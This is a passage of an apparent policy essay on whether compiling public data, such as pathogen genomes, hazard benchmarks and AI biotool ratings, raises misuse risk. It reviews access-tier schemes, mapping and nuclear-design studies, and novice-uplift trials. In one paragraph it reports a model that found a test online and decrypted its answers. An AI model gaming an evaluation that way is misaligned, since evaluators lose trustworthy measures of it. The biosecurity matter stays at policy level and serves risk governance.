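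Ajeya Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) makes a more detailed case for openness. Cotra helped investigate an AI incident for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. She is concerned with the risk that people lose control of AI systems, rather than with misuse. She sees little point in asking outsiders to verify AI companies' claims about this risk, because most are too vague to confirm or disprove. She wants companies and independent investigators to produce much more evidence and to share as much of it as they can.

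Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn from each other's safety work in enough detail to copy it, which competitors find hard to arrange privately. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving quickly, could help set safety standards. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only its verdict, outsiders can't tell whether it did a good job or was too friendly to the company.

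All three benefits would apply to evidence about misuse, but the risks of sharing it are different. Other companies could learn from a detailed account of how a company stops its model from helping with weapons, but attackers could also use it to get around those protections. Cotra accepts some limits on sharing even for her own subject, and expects investigators to remove some material to protect companies' intellectual property. METR's report on the incident described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

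The main objection to the argument from benefits is that it does not show that every field of a data set must be public. A hospital choosing between two models needs their names, versions, scores and margins of error, and the date of the test, but not the prompts that broke the safeguards. The Institute's finding about capability and resistance is just as informative without those prompts, and a regulator that needs them could ask for them privately.

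Cotra's point about judging evaluators helps explain the drawback of withholding fields. Without the test items, readers cannot check whether the questions were sensible or the marking was fair. A second evaluator could inspect the items in confidence, but readers would then have to trust two organisations instead of one. This is a good reason to publish harmless details of a test, but a much weaker one for publishing a working attack.

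### The 2004 study of pathogen genomes

The US government faced a similar choice over biological data after the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001. By 2003, free online databases held the complete genomes of more than 100 disease-causing microbes, including smallpox, anthrax and Ebola. The Department of Homeland Security, the CIA and two science agencies paid for a National Research Council study, *Seeking Security* (2004), on whether the genomes should stay freely available.

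The study's committee asked which policy on releasing pathogen genomes would provide the greatest overall biological security. It assumed that someone might misuse the data, but it also counted natural outbreaks as a threat. It recommended no change to existing policy and wanted everyone to have rapid, unrestricted access to the genomes, notes on what the genes do, and the online tools for analysing them. It made exceptions for information that the government had classified or was using in criminal investigations.

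The committee's first reason for supporting openness was that it had worked during the 2003 SARS outbreak, when scientists shared data quickly. The committee thought that restrictions would have slowed the response. Nobody could predict which scientists would benefit from which data, and the genomes that officials would most want to restrict were also the most useful for developing treatments.

The committee also doubted that restrictions would work. A genome fits in a file of a few megabytes, and copies already existed around the world. Anyone the United States refused could use a database in another country. At 2003 prices, a well-equipped laboratory could sequence the plague bacterium again for about $80,000.

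Finally, the committee argued that pathogen genomes were not uniquely dangerous. A genome did not show how to make a microbe more harmful, and data on harmless relatives or human genes could be useful for the same purpose. The notes attached to genes were also often unreliable. Scientists had labelled many genes as contributing to disease, but later experiments frequently failed to confirm this.

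Many people at the committee's workshop initially liked a compromise in which anyone could use the databases after giving a name, address and institution. The committee rejected this too. It thought that a determined attacker would get around the requirement, and that scientists would worry about competitors learning what they were working on. The head of the main US genome database said that use of a website about genetic tests rose severalfold when it stopped requiring registration. Some of the new visitors may have just been curious, so the increase does not show how much research the requirement had prevented.

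The study is a useful precedent, but it differs from an AI catalogue in two ways. Scientific journals generally required researchers to deposit genomes in a public database before publishing, so the information often first became public there. The sponsors had also asked for the views of working biologists, which security officials would then combine with their own knowledge, so the recommendation is not a verdict from both groups.

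The National Research Council committee considered whether gathering data could itself create a risk. It described tools that link many kinds of biological data as among the most potent research tools ever built, and acknowledged that they might make it easier to enhance a pathogen. It concluded that people were more likely to use them to develop treatments. The committee therefore accepted that combining the data made it more powerful, but expected the benefits to outweigh the harm.

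#### What has changed since 2004

The most important change is that AI models can learn from the data. The committee thought that a genome was dangerous only to someone with "a sophisticated ability to exploit" it. A model may now supply part of that ability. The committee also thought that measurements of how genes behave were of little use to terrorists at the time, because the few useful results lay among hundreds of thousands of others. Machine learning is good at finding patterns in large amounts of data, so this protection has probably weakened.

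Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, report that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a call to prevent harmful uses of AI models trained on biological data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* justifies the data controls they support on the grounds that a model's capabilities depend closely on its training data. Jaspreet Pannu, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access to sensitive data, but that "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet". Pannu's position is close to the registration system that the committee rejected.

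The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. The National Research Council recommended regular reviews in case later advances justified new restrictions, and AI is the kind of advance it had in mind. Its practical objections to controls apply mainly to data that people have already copied. Controls on new data could work better if other countries adopted them and nobody could cheaply produce the same data again.

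The committee's argument about outbreaks still applies, however. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, a 2026 post by a writer at the University of Virginia, raises this question about the latest proposals. A week's wait to approve each researcher might hardly matter in an ordinary year but could do serious harm at the start of a pandemic.

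## The case for deciding by content and grading access

You can't tell whether publishing a data set is dangerous just from knowing that it compiles public items. That description fits both a table of chess openings and a file of annotated virus genomes. People who hold a third view therefore think access should depend on what someone could do with the set or what a model could learn from it.

A compiler can limit access to results without withholding them entirely. Under managed access, a provider releases material only to people it has checked, or only under set conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already vet users who want advanced AI capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A compiler could manage access to a data set in the same way, or could publish some of the fields and restrict the rest.

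Deciding by content is difficult because somebody has to judge what a compilation makes possible, preferably before anyone misuses it. People have tried this with pathogen data, test questions about weapons, and ratings of biological software.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

The most detailed scheme covers biological data. In *Science* in February 2026, Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and colleagues proposed that governments and research funders restrict a narrow set of pathogen data and leave almost everything else open. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, which Bloomfield and Jaspreet Pannu wrote with a slightly different team, gives more detail.

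The scheme sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could probably learn from them. Each level includes the safeguards of the levels below it. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems don't correspond.

| Level | What a model could learn | Who gets access | Examples of added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing listed below; this covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
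| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi) | Users whom the provider can identify | Download limits, access logs |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with an accredited identity | Hardware keys, watermarks |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause severe disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Users with approval for a particular use | Secure research environments, decoy records |
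| BDL-4 | What makes variants of possible pandemic viruses worse in these ways than known natural strains | Users who pass a screening first | Facial recognition, records of where data came from |

BDL-1 data show what a virus is made of. Data at the higher levels mostly connect its makeup to what it does, such as how easily it spreads. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, Pannu guessed that about 99% of biological data would be BDL-0, and that the top two levels would affect perhaps a few dozen laboratories or fewer. Nobody keeps a count, and she said it was harder to see what private laboratories produce than what government-funded ones produce.

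Some of the safeguards are not ready. A watermark is a hidden identifier that lets officials trace a leaked copy, but it is hard to make one that survives editing or laboratory work. A decoy is a fake record that alerts the provider when someone opens it, but honest researchers might mistake it for real data.

#### Trusted research environments

Data at the top two levels would normally stay inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where approved researchers run their programs on the data without downloading it. England's OpenSAFELY, for example, runs researchers' code on health records and gives them the results without showing them anyone's file.

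Health-data environments check that results do not identify patients. A biological one would also check them for dangerous sequences or laboratory instructions. Trained models are harder to deal with than ordinary results, because a model trained on BDL-4 data might retain much of what made the data dangerous. The group would therefore bar people from exporting the parameters of models trained on high-hazard content. It acknowledges that existing environments have not had to support large AI training runs, which need far more computing power than most health research.

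A framework from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, covers access to biological AI tools themselves. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post by an academic at the University of Virginia, describes its four levels of risk. At the lowest level, developers need not check users. At the highest, which includes models trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens, users would have to document their project and work under institutional oversight. The two proposals complement each other, because restricting the data would achieve little if anyone could download a model trained on them.

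#### Who would decide

Bloomfield and Pannu's group wants Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the classification rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting them, and a local or regional committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline. The Board itself would review the most worrying types of experiment. Scientists who disagreed with a ruling could appeal to an independent body.

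The deadlines and appeals are a response to problems at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. NIH committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, some scientists have found their decisions arbitrary, and appealing is difficult or impossible. The group also wants a regulator that does not fund the research it oversees, and rules that bind private laboratories as well as grant holders. In *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discussed NIH grant conditions as one means of enforcement, alongside a mandatory federal system.

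The group also says that rules should leave little room for personal judgement. It criticises American policies that have scientists judge whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated". Its own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same phrase, so they currently share this weakness. The group expects the Board to replace them with specific virus families, data types and quantities. Such rules would be easier to apply, but they may miss an unexpected combination of data.

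### Old data in a new form

The scheme would govern only newly created data, so a compilation of existing public data would normally fall outside it. Limiting the scheme in this way avoids the National Research Council's objection about files that people have already copied. Pannu also regards functional data as a useful point of control because producing them takes money, expertise and a laboratory.

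However, people can make old data much more useful without doing new experiments. Suppose a team takes 200 published papers on a virus, corrects the errors, converts the measurements to one scale and links each result to the right genetic sequence. A model might learn something from the merged file that it could not learn from any of the papers. The file could then fit the definition of BDL-3, even though every measurement in it was already public.

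The proposal does not settle whether that team has created new data. Its review starts before a scientist collects experimental data, so people who only merge published results might never have their work reviewed by a committee. This gap could matter. The group notes the argument that a lack of standardised, high-quality data has slowed the development of biological models, and if that is right, cleaning and labelling old data could remove an obstacle.

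The gap may be smaller than this suggests. When asked how far biology would get if drug companies pooled their private data, Pannu expected only a modest gain. She thought progress depended more on robots systematically producing large amounts of new data. But she was talking about biology in general, and merging data could matter more for a narrow task where the relevant measurements already exist.

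One way to close the gap would be to treat a merged file as new when the compiler adds links, labels or corrections that substantially change what a model could learn. A plain copy of existing files would stay exempt. Under the proposal, the Board's rules could already consider the quantity of data, and providers could look for users who access unusual combinations of data sets. But providers can only monitor data they hold, and the 200 papers would still be public.

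Anyone could merge the same public results, so restricting the compiled file would help only while merging them remained slow and difficult. As AI agents improve, restricting the same file might be justified one year and not the next.

### What the makers of WMDP released

Test questions can also be graded by content. An early example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted to help researchers measure hazardous knowledge in models and develop ways to remove it (unlearning). They argued that AI companies' private tests held this research back. The questions cost over $200,000 to write. The paper reports 4,157 questions, but *ICCU* (2026), a later study of unlearning, lists 3,668.

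Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three bands. They considered general science safe, and detailed knowledge of how to make or use a weapon too dangerous to publish. They wrote their questions about the band in between, choosing topics that lead to, are close to, or form part of the dangerous material. They expected a model's score on these topics to indicate how much it knew about the most dangerous ones.

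The team then screened its questions, immediately removing any that seemed sensitive to experts. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped the team comply with American export controls. Cybersecurity questions did not get the extra expert check because most of the experts' concerns were about biology and chemistry. The team might decide differently now, since AI companies have become much more worried about their models' hacking abilities.

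The screening removed 122 biology questions and left 1,520 for publication, so about 7% were withheld. Li and colleagues kept the withheld questions as a private set and used them to test whether the public questions were a good substitute. They gave both sets to two models, before and after unlearning, and each model's accuracy was similar on the two sets. After unlearning, one model's score on the public biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%.

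This is useful evidence that a compiler can withhold the most sensitive items without making a test much less informative, but it comes from only two models and one subject. It does not show that the published questions were harmless. The team relied on experts in judging that the topics were unlikely to add significant risk.

Later test makers, including Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute, have often withheld more of their material, and not only to prevent misuse. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from an international conference, recommended keeping test materials secure so that AI developers could not game the tests.

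Encrypting the answers in a public file may not be enough to protect them. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, described an Anthropic report in which Claude Opus 4.6, faced with a question it could not solve, found the whole test online and worked out how to decrypt the answers.

### The Global Risk Index

The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools is itself a compilation that rates tools by how much they might help someone do harm. These tools are specialised AI models that, for example, design proteins or predict a pathogen's properties. RAND Europe, a policy research institute, produced the index with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

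*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) identified 1,131 tools from 76 countries in eight categories, from protein engineering to the automation of experiments. It assessed 57 of the most advanced for capabilities relevant to misuse, maturity and availability, and combined the results into a score for each tool.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 tools as "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 as "Amber", meaning follow-up should be considered. The other 29 needed no immediate action. According to Zakaria, over 60% of the Red tools were open source, which means at least eight of the 13.

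Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues pointed out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the Index does not identify the 57 tools. A named list would have given attackers a shortlist of worrying tools, many of them free to download. A government can still learn from the published figures that the problem extends well beyond one or two tools, and that controls on a few large companies would miss much of it.

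Withholding the names prevents outside biologists from checking whether a Red tool deserves its rating, and it prevents universities from using the Index to review the tools on their own computers. It also gives only limited protection, because a specialist could guess some of the names, though a novice probably could not.

RAND is building a successor, an observatory, that will make the division more formal. The public will see summaries and charts on a website, while trusted government users will get the detailed assessments. Developers will have a separate calculator for estimating the risk of their own tools, so they should be able to act on a problem without seeing everyone else's ratings. The observatory is also meant to search the web automatically for new tools. If this works, the restricted version will become more valuable to an attacker over time, because it will be more complete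 and current than a single report.

### Objections to graded access

Small laboratories may struggle to afford a trusted research environment, especially one with enough secure computing power to train AI models. Bloomfield and Pannu's group wants Congress to pay for a shared platform, with usage fees covering some of the running costs. This would help American laboratories, but researchers elsewhere might still have to pay or wait. The *Science* article, as quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), urges governments not to exclude people from poorer institutions or countries, though this is difficult to arrange.

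University scientists also have little reason to volunteer for managed access. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, whose author sits on academic promotion committees, reports that these committees now reward sharing software openly, but that most would give little credit for a managed release. A researcher who chose one would do extra work, pay to maintain the service for years, and perhaps harm their career. Funders could change this by paying for managed access and counting it as a contribution.

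The *Science* article recommends expert panels that could lift restrictions on "relevant data" to avoid slowing the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* questions whether a panel could act quickly enough. Scientists published the first genome of the virus on 10 January 2020, before anyone knew how far it would spread. Vaccine makers were choosing candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Under the proposed levels, the genome would probably have been at least BDL-1, and studies of how mutations affected infection could have been BDL-3 or BDL-4.

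The wording of the exception matters too. Pannu pointed out that vaccine designers knew which protein to target because of earlier research on the virus behind the first SARS outbreak. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes lifting restrictions on data about the pathogen causing an outbreak, which might leave data on its relatives restricted. An exception for "relevant data" could cover both. An exception that took effect automatically and was reviewed afterwards would also be faster than one that waited for a committee to meet.

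Approved users might leak the data, and attackers might pose as approved users. Pannu answers that the controls mainly target lone individuals and small groups, because a state has little use for a virus that would infect its own population. She thinks even minor barriers would make a difference to these people, which seems plausible for someone who would otherwise download a file anonymously. But a leak by any one user could make the file public for good. This is a strong reason to prefer trusted research environments, where users don't get a copy, over registration followed by a download.

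Other countries could publish equivalent data. Rozenshtein and colleagues described American leadership as important because the United States generates most of the data in the top levels, so its rules would have a large effect at first. Bloomfield and Pannu's group accepts that the scheme will work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts something similar. Pannu is hopeful because China has as much interest as the United States in preventing a pandemic. Even so, the two governments might disagree about which data to restrict or how to verify each other's compliance.

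Finally, the scheme may restrict the wrong data. Developers have reduced models' abilities with viruses by leaving viral data out of training, but Pannu wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by Euronews (2026) that developers have had to guess which data matter. The levels are based on the assumption that functional data are especially important for dangerous capabilities, but several models already predict from genetic sequences alone how well viral variants will survive and reproduce.

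If sequences are enough, restricting new functional data would burden researchers and protect very little, because many of the sequences are already public. The group calls its levels hypotheses and wants researchers to test them by adding and removing particular data sets, and it wants the Board to revisit the rules regularly. A government can lift an unnecessary restriction later, but researchers would still have lost time.

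## Does gathered information change what a person can do?

All three views depend on what stops most would-be attackers. They may struggle to find and judge information, or they may lack practical skill, materials or patience. As the earlier search example showed, a compilation would help them much more if the main obstacle is finding and judging information.

Nobody can run a trial with real attackers, so the closest studies use experts who take the role of attackers, or volunteers who attempt tasks similar to an attack under supervision.

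### Public maps after September 2001

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, US agencies had to decide quickly, and with little guidance, which maps and location data to remove from their websites. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency paid for a study of whether such data helped attackers, which John Baker, Beth Lachman and colleagues at RAND published as *Mapping the Risks* (2004). It is probably the closest thing to a direct study of compiled public data, because many of the items they assessed were compilations, such as a national atlas with files on population, water and land cover.

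The researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes and offices that published location data. From these they chose 629 data sets that seemed especially likely to contain sensitive information about places such as dams, airports and power stations. They rated how useful each data set would be to an attacker, from "high" (the attack would be impossible without it) to "none". They also rated how easily an attacker could get the same information elsewhere, including by visiting the place in person.

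| Judgement | Data sets | Share of the 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Looked relevant at first glance | 493 | 78.4% |
| Essential to an attack | 0 | 0% |
| Potentially useful but not essential | 36 | 5.7% |
| Potentially useful and hard to replace | 4 | 0.6% |

Specialists in map data made the 78% estimate alone. The figure fell to about 6% because they then went through the data sets with colleagues who study how attackers choose and plan their targets, and who supplied the usefulness ratings. Much of what had looked relevant was general location information, which anyone could get from a road map. People who know a data set well may therefore be poor judges of its danger if they know little about attackers.

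RAND attributed the low figures mainly to attackers' flexibility. The information needed to pick a target is available almost everywhere. Planning an attack takes current, detailed knowledge of a particular site. Public data seldom contained this knowledge, and attackers would rather get it by looking for themselves. An attacker who lacked some fact could usually switch to another target or method. The researchers thought that attackers tend to settle for a good enough plan. If so, a tool for finding the best target would be worth little to them.

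The researchers found one offshore oil platform's location on nautical charts, which ships need so they don't hit it. They found more detailed information in a diving magazine and in a television episode set on the platform. Removing the federal web page would therefore have achieved very little. But few attackers would think to check a diving magazine, so a list that included it could lead them to information they would otherwise have missed.

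A press release announced the study as *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004), but the study's own conclusions were more cautious. The study did not examine, partly for lack of time, whether combining data from different sources could create new and sensitive information. According to the study, its results also did not rule out an attacker gaining something by putting separate pieces together. The low percentages are therefore weak evidence against the mosaic effect.

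The researchers did look at some data that agencies had already combined. None of the 629 data sets rated higher than medium on usefulness and uniqueness together. Of the 70 rated low or medium, about 40% were tools for analysing or comparing sites, often by joining several kinds of information. That share might suggest that combining data makes it more useful to attackers, but only if such tools were less common in the whole sample. The researchers thought that simple analysis of other sources could reproduce most of these tools.

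The test for uniqueness also partly depends on an assumed answer to the dispute. Suppose ten public web pages each contain a tenth of a database. A judge could reasonably call the database easy to replace, but that would be wrong if having to gather the pages is what stops people. The rating scale partly accounted for this by including how hard the information would be to re-create, but the judges estimated that difficulty, and no novice was timed trying to do it.

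Baker, Lachman and colleagues called their ratings rough estimates. When in doubt, they rated a data set as more useful, so the true share of useful ones could be below 6%. They also chose data sets that looked sensitive, so the share among all federal location data is probably lower still. But agencies had put two of the four highest-rated data sets behind passwords, and the researchers could not open them.

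### The Nth Country Experiment

By 1964 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American officials wanted to know how easily the next one, the "Nth country", could design its own. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons, ran an experiment to test this. Its aim, according to a declassified document quoted by Gizmodo, was to learn whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design from unclassified technology.

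The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment"* (2003) reports that two physicists produced a "credible" design after three person-years of work. Frank's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967) lists three physicists for the design chapter, which is followed by a critique from two other scientists. In interviews, the participants said they had learned that their weapon, if built, would have been about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

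The Nuclear Museum is less sure that the physicists succeeded, because the government has removed so much from the published report. Their design became secret even though they had used only public sources. The Energy Department also withheld the bibliography of unclassified publications they had read. Reviewers evidently thought the list was worth hiding, but that doesn't show it would have helped anyone.

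The experiment is good evidence that scattered sources do not stop trained people who have plenty of time. It is much weaker evidence about novices. Like the experienced baker in the earlier recipe example, a physicist can spot most mistakes without an editor's help. These physicists also had years to do the work and only had to produce a design on paper, not obtain nuclear material or build anything. The experiment's conclusion was about governments with limited resources, not individuals.

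The experiment also had no second team that started with the papers already gathered. Such a team might have finished a year earlier, or at almost the same time if most of the work was physics. Without that comparison, the experiment cannot show how much a compilation would have helped even experts.

### Novices in a laboratory

Recent trials of AI models provide better evidence about novices. METR (2026) notes that by early 2025 one OpenAI model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It was unclear whether a beginner could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

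Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of practice in the main techniques. They worked alone in a stocked laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with objectives but no instructions. Everyone could use the internet. The researchers randomly selected 77 people to also have access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, and blocked AI tools for the other 76.

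The tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed three of them: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that carried a fluorescent marker. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting a person's chance of finishing by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

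The researchers combined the results from all five tasks in the trial to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They planned this analysis only after the trial, and the interval includes 1, which would mean AI had no effect. The upper end of the interval suggests that these models were unlikely to have tripled or quadrupled novices' chance of success.

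#### Where people got stuck

Participants with AI tended to get further even when they did not finish. They had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier.

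The DNA task is more informative about searching. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often suggested incorrect sequences and reagents. They had more trouble knowing whether an answer was right than finding one quickly. A checked reference might have helped them more than a chatbot did, which supports the argument that a compilation could add most through curation.

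More than half of the novices in the internet group learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher, although the researchers had expected the task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Scattered public information was therefore enough for one skill that looked difficult, but only five of the 76 people in the internet group completed the core sequence with it.

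A lack of persistence explains only part of the failure. Although the researchers paid participants by the hour, 25 people dropped out or missed too many sessions. The other 128 attended nearly every session, but at least 119 of them did not complete the sequence.

The trial provides little evidence about how hard it is to obtain materials, because Hong and colleagues provided the equipment and supplies. Participants had to pick the right items from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, but they did not have to buy anything or set up a laboratory. Someone working alone would also have to do both, so better information would probably remove a smaller share of their difficulties.

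#### How much weight the trial can bear

The trial was too small for the success rates it found. The researchers planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. At the actual rates, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The similar results for the two groups are therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

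Outside forecasters also overestimated the success rate. Experts expected 12%, and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected 27%. This is a reason for caution about *Mapping the Risks*, which also relied on experts' judgments of what attackers would find useful but, unlike the forecasts, did not have them checked by a trial.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked forecasters what a larger effect would mean. They thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The smaller increase in risk would make sense if other obstacles remained after people got better at laboratory work. But the estimate is an opinion about an event for which there is very little data.

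The trial's age is another limitation. Most of its models were available in June 2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Later models may give fewer wrong answers, and people may have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

### Tasks on paper

AI has helped novices much more with tasks that don't require hands-on work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI as with the internet alone (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with AI. The AI Security Institute's figure of 4.7 for written laboratory protocols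 is similar.

These figures make the contrast with the laboratory trial look larger than it is, because they are ratios of odds, while the 1.4 is a ratio of probabilities. For the task of growing cells, for example, people with AI had 1.25 times the probability of success but about 1.8 times the odds. Even so, AI clearly helped more with written tasks than in the laboratory. The need for practical skill probably explains some of the gap, although the tasks and participants also differed.

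In the paper trial, AI helped on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was a long virology task for which the researchers gave every participant the key published paper. People with the internet alone averaged 0.582 and people with AI averaged 0.534, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang, Knight and colleagues suggested that AI had less to add because providing the paper left participants with a reading problem instead of a search problem.

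If they are right, much of AI's help to novices on the other tasks was in finding the source, and a compilation might do the same. But nobody attempted the virology task without the paper, so the trial can't show how much the paper helped. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to answer. Any of these problems could have hidden a benefit from AI.

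In the same trial, the researchers used AI to classify participants' written answers. Access to a model increased the correction of major errors by 37 percentage points, although the interval ran from about 6 to 67. The researchers found no significant change in independent research and concluded that error correction might explain the improvement better than information gathering.

### From an AI assistant to a catalogue

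These trials all compared an AI assistant with the internet, not a catalogue with scattered papers. The internet already contains textbooks, instructional videos and many compilations. An assistant also does things a catalogue cannot, such as explaining a term or answering a question about a failed attempt.

A catalogue that merely collects papers would probably help novices in a laboratory less than an assistant does. The assistant can find, organise and explain the sources, and it still gives novices only modest help. This reasoning is weaker for a catalogue that an expert has checked, because the assistants in the laboratory trial often gave novices wrong answers.

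The argument is stronger for a table of AI capability scores, which can help a novice only by helping them choose a better model. Hong and colleagues had already made that choice for their participants, selecting leading models partly by their biology test scores, and had removed the safety filters. The models still appear to have helped participants only modestly, though the trial was too small to give a firm answer and current models could help more.

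The results on paper are a reason not to dismiss the risk. A catalogue might make a large difference to a harmful task that is mainly reading, planning or writing code, but neither of the trials with a large effect tested one.

### A trial that would test compiling

A direct test would give everyone access to the same public sources and vary only whether someone had gathered and organised them. The task could be harmless, as long as the relevant papers were scattered and the work required some practical skill. For example, participants could try to dye wool with plants so that the colour survives ten washes. They would have to choose a plant and a method, judge conflicting advice and then do the dyeing.

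| Group | What participants receive besides the internet |
|---|---|
| Scattered sources | Nothing |
| List | Links to fifty public papers on plant dyes |
| Compilation | The same links, with the results checked, ranked and put into one format |

Researchers would randomly assign people to the three groups, then give half of each group an AI assistant and block AI tools for the other half. Everyone would have the same dyeing equipment and eight weeks. The main outcome would be the share of people whose wool passed the washing test, judged by someone who did not know which group they were in. Researchers would also record when each person first chose a suitable method, how long they spent searching and where they gave up.

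If the list helped as much as the compilation, finding the papers was probably the main obstacle. If only the compilation helped, people needed someone to judge the papers for them. If neither helped, the obstacle was probably a lack of practical skill. If the compilation helped only people without AI, that would support the argument that AI has made compilations less useful to attackers.

The task would have to be easy enough for a reasonable number of people to finish, because the study needs more participants when success is rare. Suppose a compilation makes success 1.4 times as likely, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% significance threshold. If 5% of people would succeed without the compilation, the researchers need about 2,200 people in each of the two groups they compare. If half would succeed without it, they need about 90 in each.

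Dyeing wool is an imperfect stand-in for work with viruses because it does not require sterile conditions. Growing plants from small pieces of tissue would be a closer match, but it would take longer and need more equipment. Researchers could also include experienced dyers to test whether people with practical skill benefit less from a compilation because they already know how to find the sources.

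A smaller experiment could test whether a table of AI scores changes what people can do. Researchers could ask novices to choose a model for diagnosing diseases in garden plants from photographs, show half of the novices a ranking of models, and then compare the accuracy of the two groups' diagnoses. If most people without the ranking chose a model nearly as good as those chosen with it, the ranking would have added little. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with obscure models in the ranking, the most worrying case in the earlier analysis.

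Neither experiment would reproduce the motives of a real attacker, who might keep trying for years after a paid volunteer gave up. That persistence could make a catalogue less important, because the attacker would eventually find the sources anyway, or more important, if the attacker was willing to learn the practical skills but kept following bad advice.

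## Does gathered data change what a model can do?

The trials with novices were about people. A second factual dispute is whether training an AI model on an organised data set gives it abilities that it would not get from the same facts scattered across the web. If it does, organising public data could create a hazard without adding new facts. If it doesn't, restricting organised data sets would achieve little while the facts stayed online.

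Scattered information is much less of an obstacle to a model than to a person. A developer downloads hundreds of millions of pages and trains the model on all of them, so nobody needs to know which page contains a particular fact. A compilation could still help by including data that the developer missed, removing errors, or adding labels, such as a laboratory measurement beside the genetic sequence it describes.

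Most experiments so far test only how including or excluding data affects a model. Researchers leave some data out of training and measure what the model can't do as a result.

### Models trained without viral data

The AI model ESM3 generates proteins, and Evo 2 predicts and generates DNA sequences. Their developers released open-weight versions of both, but left viral data out of the training sets to make misuse harder. For the open version of ESM3, they removed sequences unique to viruses and those on an official list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. For Evo 2, they removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes.

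The exclusions seem to have worked as intended. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the open version of ESM3 became substantially worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, with little loss on other proteins. According to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Evo 2 did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans. But nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done with the missing genomes, so we can't tell how much the exclusion lowered its performance.

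Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison with smaller protein models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one copy on a large public database of protein sequences and others on the same database with some or all of the viral proteins removed. Every copy had the same amount of training.

In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. A score of 1 means the ranking matches laboratory measurements exactly, and 0 means it is unrelated to them. At the largest model size, removing the viral proteins lowered the average score on viral mutations by 0.124.

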